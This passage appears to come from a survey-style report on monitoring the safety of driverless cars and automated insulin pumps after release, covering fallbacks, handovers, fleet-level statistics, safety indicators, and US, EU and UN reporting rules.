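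Engineers can give the fallback different sensors, but according to the survey, these may still share a clock, power supply or calibration procedure. They can also try to detect bad readings and reconstruct the true state from earlier data. When Zhou and colleagues did this for attacks on the glucose sensor, KnowSafe's success rate fell only from 92.8% to 88.7%. But the share of runs with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.7% to 3.5%, and low glucose is the more urgent danger.

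### Handing over to a person

A person who has stopped paying attention needs time to understand the situation. If a driver takes five seconds to start braking, a car at 15 m/s travels 75 metres before the brakes are applied and about 94 metres before it stops, compared with 26 metres in total for the automatic response. The survey concludes that people react too slowly to prevent many collisions and falls, and that an emergency button offers little protection to someone without the information, training or time to use it.

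People are more useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether a stopped car may set off again. According to the survey, a handover should give them the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left. It should also record who has control, because otherwise the person and the system may each wait for the other to act.

Insulin delivery usually allows more time to respond. KnowSafe warns users and shows them a plan, which they can carry out themselves or leave to the pump. The automatic option matters most at night, when KnowSafe's simulated runs took place, because a user may sleep through the warning.

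### Specifying the response in advance

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that designers specify five things for each condition they monitor: the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. Two illustrative entries might look like this:

| | Driverless taxi | Insulin pump |
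|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The car can stop before any obstacle in its lane | Glucose will stay above 70 mg/dL for the next hour |
| Signal | Speed and gap, ten times a second | Glucose forecast, every five minutes |
| Threshold | The next step would leave less than the stopping distance | Any forecast value below 70 |
| Response | Full braking | Stop insulin and tell the user to eat |
| Deadline | Brakes engaged within 0.5 seconds | Insulin stopped at once; food within 15 minutes |
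| Responsible | The car for braking; a remote agent for permission to continue | The pump for stopping; the user, or a relative who also gets the alert, for eating |

Writing down what the system does after an alarm can expose a plan that cannot work. In Tempe, Uber's plan gave the operator about a second to take over, with no alert when that second began.

The survey adds that monitors can fail too, so designers should specify what happens when a signal is missing or out of date. They should also limit automatic retries, because each time a robot repeats the same recovery it can add wear, delay and unwanted contact.

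## Monitoring whole fleets: incident reports, safety indicators and legal duties

A fallback handles one alarm on one machine, but finding out whether that kind of alarm is becoming more common requires records from the whole fleet. Collecting those records is the main task of post-market monitoring, in which manufacturers and regulators gather and review safety data after a product's release.

Fleet records can also separate causes that look alike on a single device. A conformance check on one insulin pump cannot easily distinguish a fault in the pump from a change in its user's body. Among 10,000 users, some will exercise more than last month and others less, so these differences largely cancel out. If insulin suddenly seems weaker for everyone whose cartridges came from one batch, the batch is the likely cause.

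### How fast a fleet can detect a change

Suppose a fleet has one minor collision per million miles, and a software update doubles that rate. The company knows the old rate from long experience. It counts collisions over the next n million miles and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the change (the power).

If nothing has changed, it should count about n collisions, with a standard deviation of √n. If the rate has doubled, it should count about 2n, with a standard deviation of √(2n). In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 20% lie more than 0.842 below it. One alarm level meets both requirements when:

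- n + 1.645·√n = 2n − 0.842·√(2n)

This gives √n ≈ 2.84 and n ≈ 8, so the company needs about 8 million miles. An exact calculation, without the normal approximation, gives about 9 million. At 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in March 2026, a fleet would drive 8 million miles in two weeks. One car driving that fleet's average mileage would need about 115 years.

The time depends heavily on how common the event is. For the same fleet:

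| Old rate of the event | Time to detect a doubling | Time to detect a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 miles | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| One per million miles | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |
| One per 100 million miles | 4 years | 14 years |

The last row is close to the rate of deaths on American roads.

These times are optimistic, because the old rate may not apply to the new conditions. If the update arrives as schools reopen, a rise could be due to the season instead of the update. The company can avoid this problem by giving the update to half the fleet and comparing the two halves on the same streets. But it then has to estimate both rates, and each half needs about 18.5 million miles, or nine weeks of driving. The release in an earlier example was in use for only six weeks.

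A company that repeats a 5% test every week will also raise a false alarm eventually, and one that tracks 100 kinds of event this way can expect about five false alarms a week. Test martingales, described earlier, allow repeated checks but usually take longer to detect a change.

### Near-misses and safety performance indicators

Because serious harm is rare, engineers look for more common events that might warn of it, such as near-misses. A near-miss could easily have caused harm but did not, as when a car stops a few centimetres from a cyclist. The idea dates back to at least 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurer, estimated that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured no one.

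UL 4600, the standard for safety cases, uses safety performance indicators, each of which pairs a measurement with a threshold and ties it to a claim in the safety case. For an insulin system, one claim might be that users eat nearly every meal they announce within 20 minutes. The pump cannot observe the meal, but its maker can count how often glucose falls after an announcement instead of rising. If the safety case allows for this after one announcement in 200 and the logs show one in 50, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

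Critics object that such indicators may not track serious harm. The rate of serious injuries is the rate of near-misses multiplied by the share that end in a serious injury, and an update can change either. Suppose a fleet has one near-miss every 10,000 miles and one in 10,000 near-misses ends in a serious injury, or one serious injury per 100 million miles. If an update halves the rate of near-misses but one in 1,000 now ends in a serious injury, serious injuries become five times as common even though the indicator has improved.

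The share does vary in practice, as the comparison of Waymo's injury crashes with those of human drivers showed. Other industries have been misled in this way. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had treated falling personal injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe.

Indicators can also distort the work they measure. Uber's one-second braking delay, which contributed to the death in Tempe, would have improved any indicator that counted sudden stops.

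The objection is strong against forecasting deaths from a total count of near-misses, but weaker against the indicators in UL 4600, because they test whether a particular assumption is true. A company that claims its cars wait for school buses doesn't need to know how many violations lead to an injury before it acts on them. Each indicator still needs a well-chosen threshold, and a hazard that nobody thought of won't have an indicator.

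### Safety cases that change after release

Field data can show that a safety case's pre-release predictions about use are wrong much sooner than they can confirm them. For example, a safety case might claim that a car has at most one collision of a certain type per million miles. By the formula for rare events, confirming this takes three million miles without such a collision. But if three occur in the first half-million miles, the claim is probably false, because a car that met it would have at least three in that distance only 1.4% of the time.

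A safety case should be revised when an indicator crosses its threshold, when even a single incident occurs of a kind it doesn't mention, or when a competitor recalls a product for a fault that this one might share. Planned changes, such as new software, a new city or a larger fleet, also call for a review. For example, a safety case for the service in the illustrative blackout should require a review before the fleet becomes too large for its remote agents to support.

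The company can respond by fixing the system, adding a safeguard, or narrowing the claim, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. It could also raise the threshold, which is sometimes right because the first threshold may have been a guess. Reviewers can judge that change only if they see the earlier versions and the reasons given. Deciding the triggers in advance also helps when a company is under pressure to keep operating, as Boeing was after the first 737 MAX crash.

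### The US crash-reporting order

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads. NHTSA issued the order in April 2025, and it took effect on June 16, 2025. The reporting duties last for three years from the date of issue. A crash counts if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

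| Deadline | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, except for towed vehicles |
| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

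A company is considered to have learned of a crash even if its only source is a news story or an unproven allegation. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 version extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five, introduced the $1,000 threshold, and ended most duplicate reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319.

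In that May 2026 notice, NHTSA kept the order unchanged after receiving 14 comments. It declined to require reports of near-misses or of each fleet's mileage, or independent checks of what companies submit. It plans a rule to make the order part of its permanent regulations.

NHTSA argues that reporting near-misses would add too much work. The numbers support this if each near-miss needs its own report. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and has a near-miss every 10,000 miles would need 41,600 hours a year, more than twice the present total for all companies. But reporting a monthly count of near-misses alongside the miles driven would take very little time.

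The order therefore covers only physical impacts. It did not require Waymo to report cases where its cars passed stopped school buses or drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything. Companies must separately tell NHTSA about safety defects, but they can do so only after recognising the defect.

### Medical devices in the United States

When an update changes an insulin system's algorithm, the system may need a new FDA review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued as final guidance in August, lets a maker include a plan for future changes in its application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they should have. Once the FDA has authorised the device with this plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each.

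For example, a plan might let a maker retrain its meal detector on new data if the new version misses no more meals than the old one in a fixed test. This speeds up repairs and stops the maker from choosing an easier test after seeing the results. But as with any software update, the new version can have a new fault that the test misses.

Device makers must already report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days. The agency is still working out how to detect the slower decline in performance caused by distribution shift. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which closed on December 1, 2025, FDA asked what should trigger a closer look at a device and how users' habits affect performance over time. The agency issued no guidance in the request, but acknowledged that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks,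 which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing surroundings. In August 2026 FDA (2026) also asked for comments on devices that use generative AI.

ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced on December 3, 2026 that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), it is looking for hospitals to help develop a monitoring framework. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, advised buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who may take a device offline. ECRI had also extended its own problem-reporting network in August to cover AI errors. Hospital-based monitoring may reveal little about insulin pumps, though, because people mostly use them at home.

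### Europe and the United Nations

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, under a written post-market monitoring plan, and to report serious incidents. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

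As adopted in 2024, the Act put medical devices in the second group and left cars largely to vehicle-approval law. Insulin systems are still supervised during the delay, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation has its own requirements for surveillance and incident reports.

For cars, the more important text is the UN regulation on automated driving. A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted it on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation No. 185, covering cars, buses and trucks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that makers must have an audited safety management system, continuously monitor and report real-world performance, and fit each vehicle with a recorder whose safety data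 are available for oversight. The regulation thus makes field monitoring part of the case for approval, whereas the US order requires only crash reports.

UN Regulation No. 185 would take effect in early 2027 if it follows the same timetable as the regulation on automated lane keeping, which was adopted in June 2020 and took effect in January 2021. Governments normally have six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation, though UN News expected these rules to take effect about a month after adoption. No. 185 will not bind companies in the United States, which is outside the treaty behind these regulations and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

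The European Commission already wants to amend it. Its October 2026 proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan would suit an event like the San Francisco blackout.

### What NIST found

A law can require monitoring before anyone knows how to do it well. In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues describe what practitioners find difficult. They held three workshops in the spring of 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring:

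- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: how people and the system interact
- security: whether the system is open to attack or misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and standards
- large-scale impacts: its wider effects on people

Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model out of date and whether anyone had set a baseline for comparison. Drift is also hard to detect because the correct answers often arrive late, are expensive to obtain, or never arrive. An insulin algorithm's forecast of glucose half an hour ahead can be checked against its sensor's reading half an hour later. But if a car wrongly classifies a school bus as not loading, the mistake may never be corrected unless somebody films it.

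Participants also asked how quick human intervention affects the measurement of drift. If remote agents correct more of a car's doubtful decisions each month, the number of visible mistakes could stay the same even though the software would be making more of them on its own. A company can detect this only if it records what the software would have done without help.

Rao and colleagues list the feedback between people and AI systems as a gap in research. One workshop participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning how users' behaviour changes as they use a system. Others said that organisations make too little use of the data their products already send back. Surveys are a poor substitute because most people ignore them and those who reply are mostly unhappy. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, which the researchers saw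 as a possible sign of neglect. The month-long IIHS studies of drivers are the kind of work participants wanted more of.

NIST AI 800-4 is mainly about generative AI, and it collects opinions without measuring how often monitoring fails. Still, problems such as missing baselines and late answers apply to cars and pumps too.

### How well reporting has worked

NHTSA says that US crash reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. But the order penalises companies for failing to report what they know and does not require them to find out more. This favours carmakers that, unlike Tesla, receive little crash data from their vehicles. NIST's participants likewise complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

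Reports can also leave out the most important fact. Cruise's first reports on the 2023 San Francisco crash did not say that its taxi had dragged a woman, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA argues that independent checks would delay reports, and says it compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. Accepting first reports unchecked is reasonable for the sake of speed, but a sample could still be independently checked later without delaying them.

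The lack of mileage data is a bigger obstacle to spotting trends. If a fleet drives twice as far, as Waymo's did within months, twice as many crash reports mean no change in safety. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning tool that was never meant for comparing companies, and says it can ask for mileage once it investigates. Asking later works when a single crash looks alarming by itself. But a doubled rate of ordinary-looking crashes, as in the calculation above, would not stand out until someone divided the number of crashes by the miles driven.

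Changes to the order also make trends harder to interpret. The new damage threshold would have reduced the number of reports in June 2025 even if the cars had driven exactly as before. NHTSA warns that some totals in its crash data exceed the number of crashes because different companies have reported the same crash with different details.

Companies hold most of the other evidence. Under the order, they can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. An outside researcher would need these items to link a group of crashes to one software release. Waymo publishes far more than the law requires, but a company with worse results would have less reason to do so. AI developers have also begun to publish reports of incidents involving software agents, and Fortune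 reported that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by October 2026.

Regulators therefore still depend on outsiders to notice problems. A media report led NHTSA to open the school-bus evaluation that preceded its recall query, and one NIST participant said that incident monitoring in general depends heavily on news coverage. Outsiders are good at noticing strange behaviour in public, especially where cameras are running, but they are much less likely to notice a pump that delivers slightly too little insulin, because the only evidence may be in the maker's logs and in glucose readings that the user attributes to a meal.
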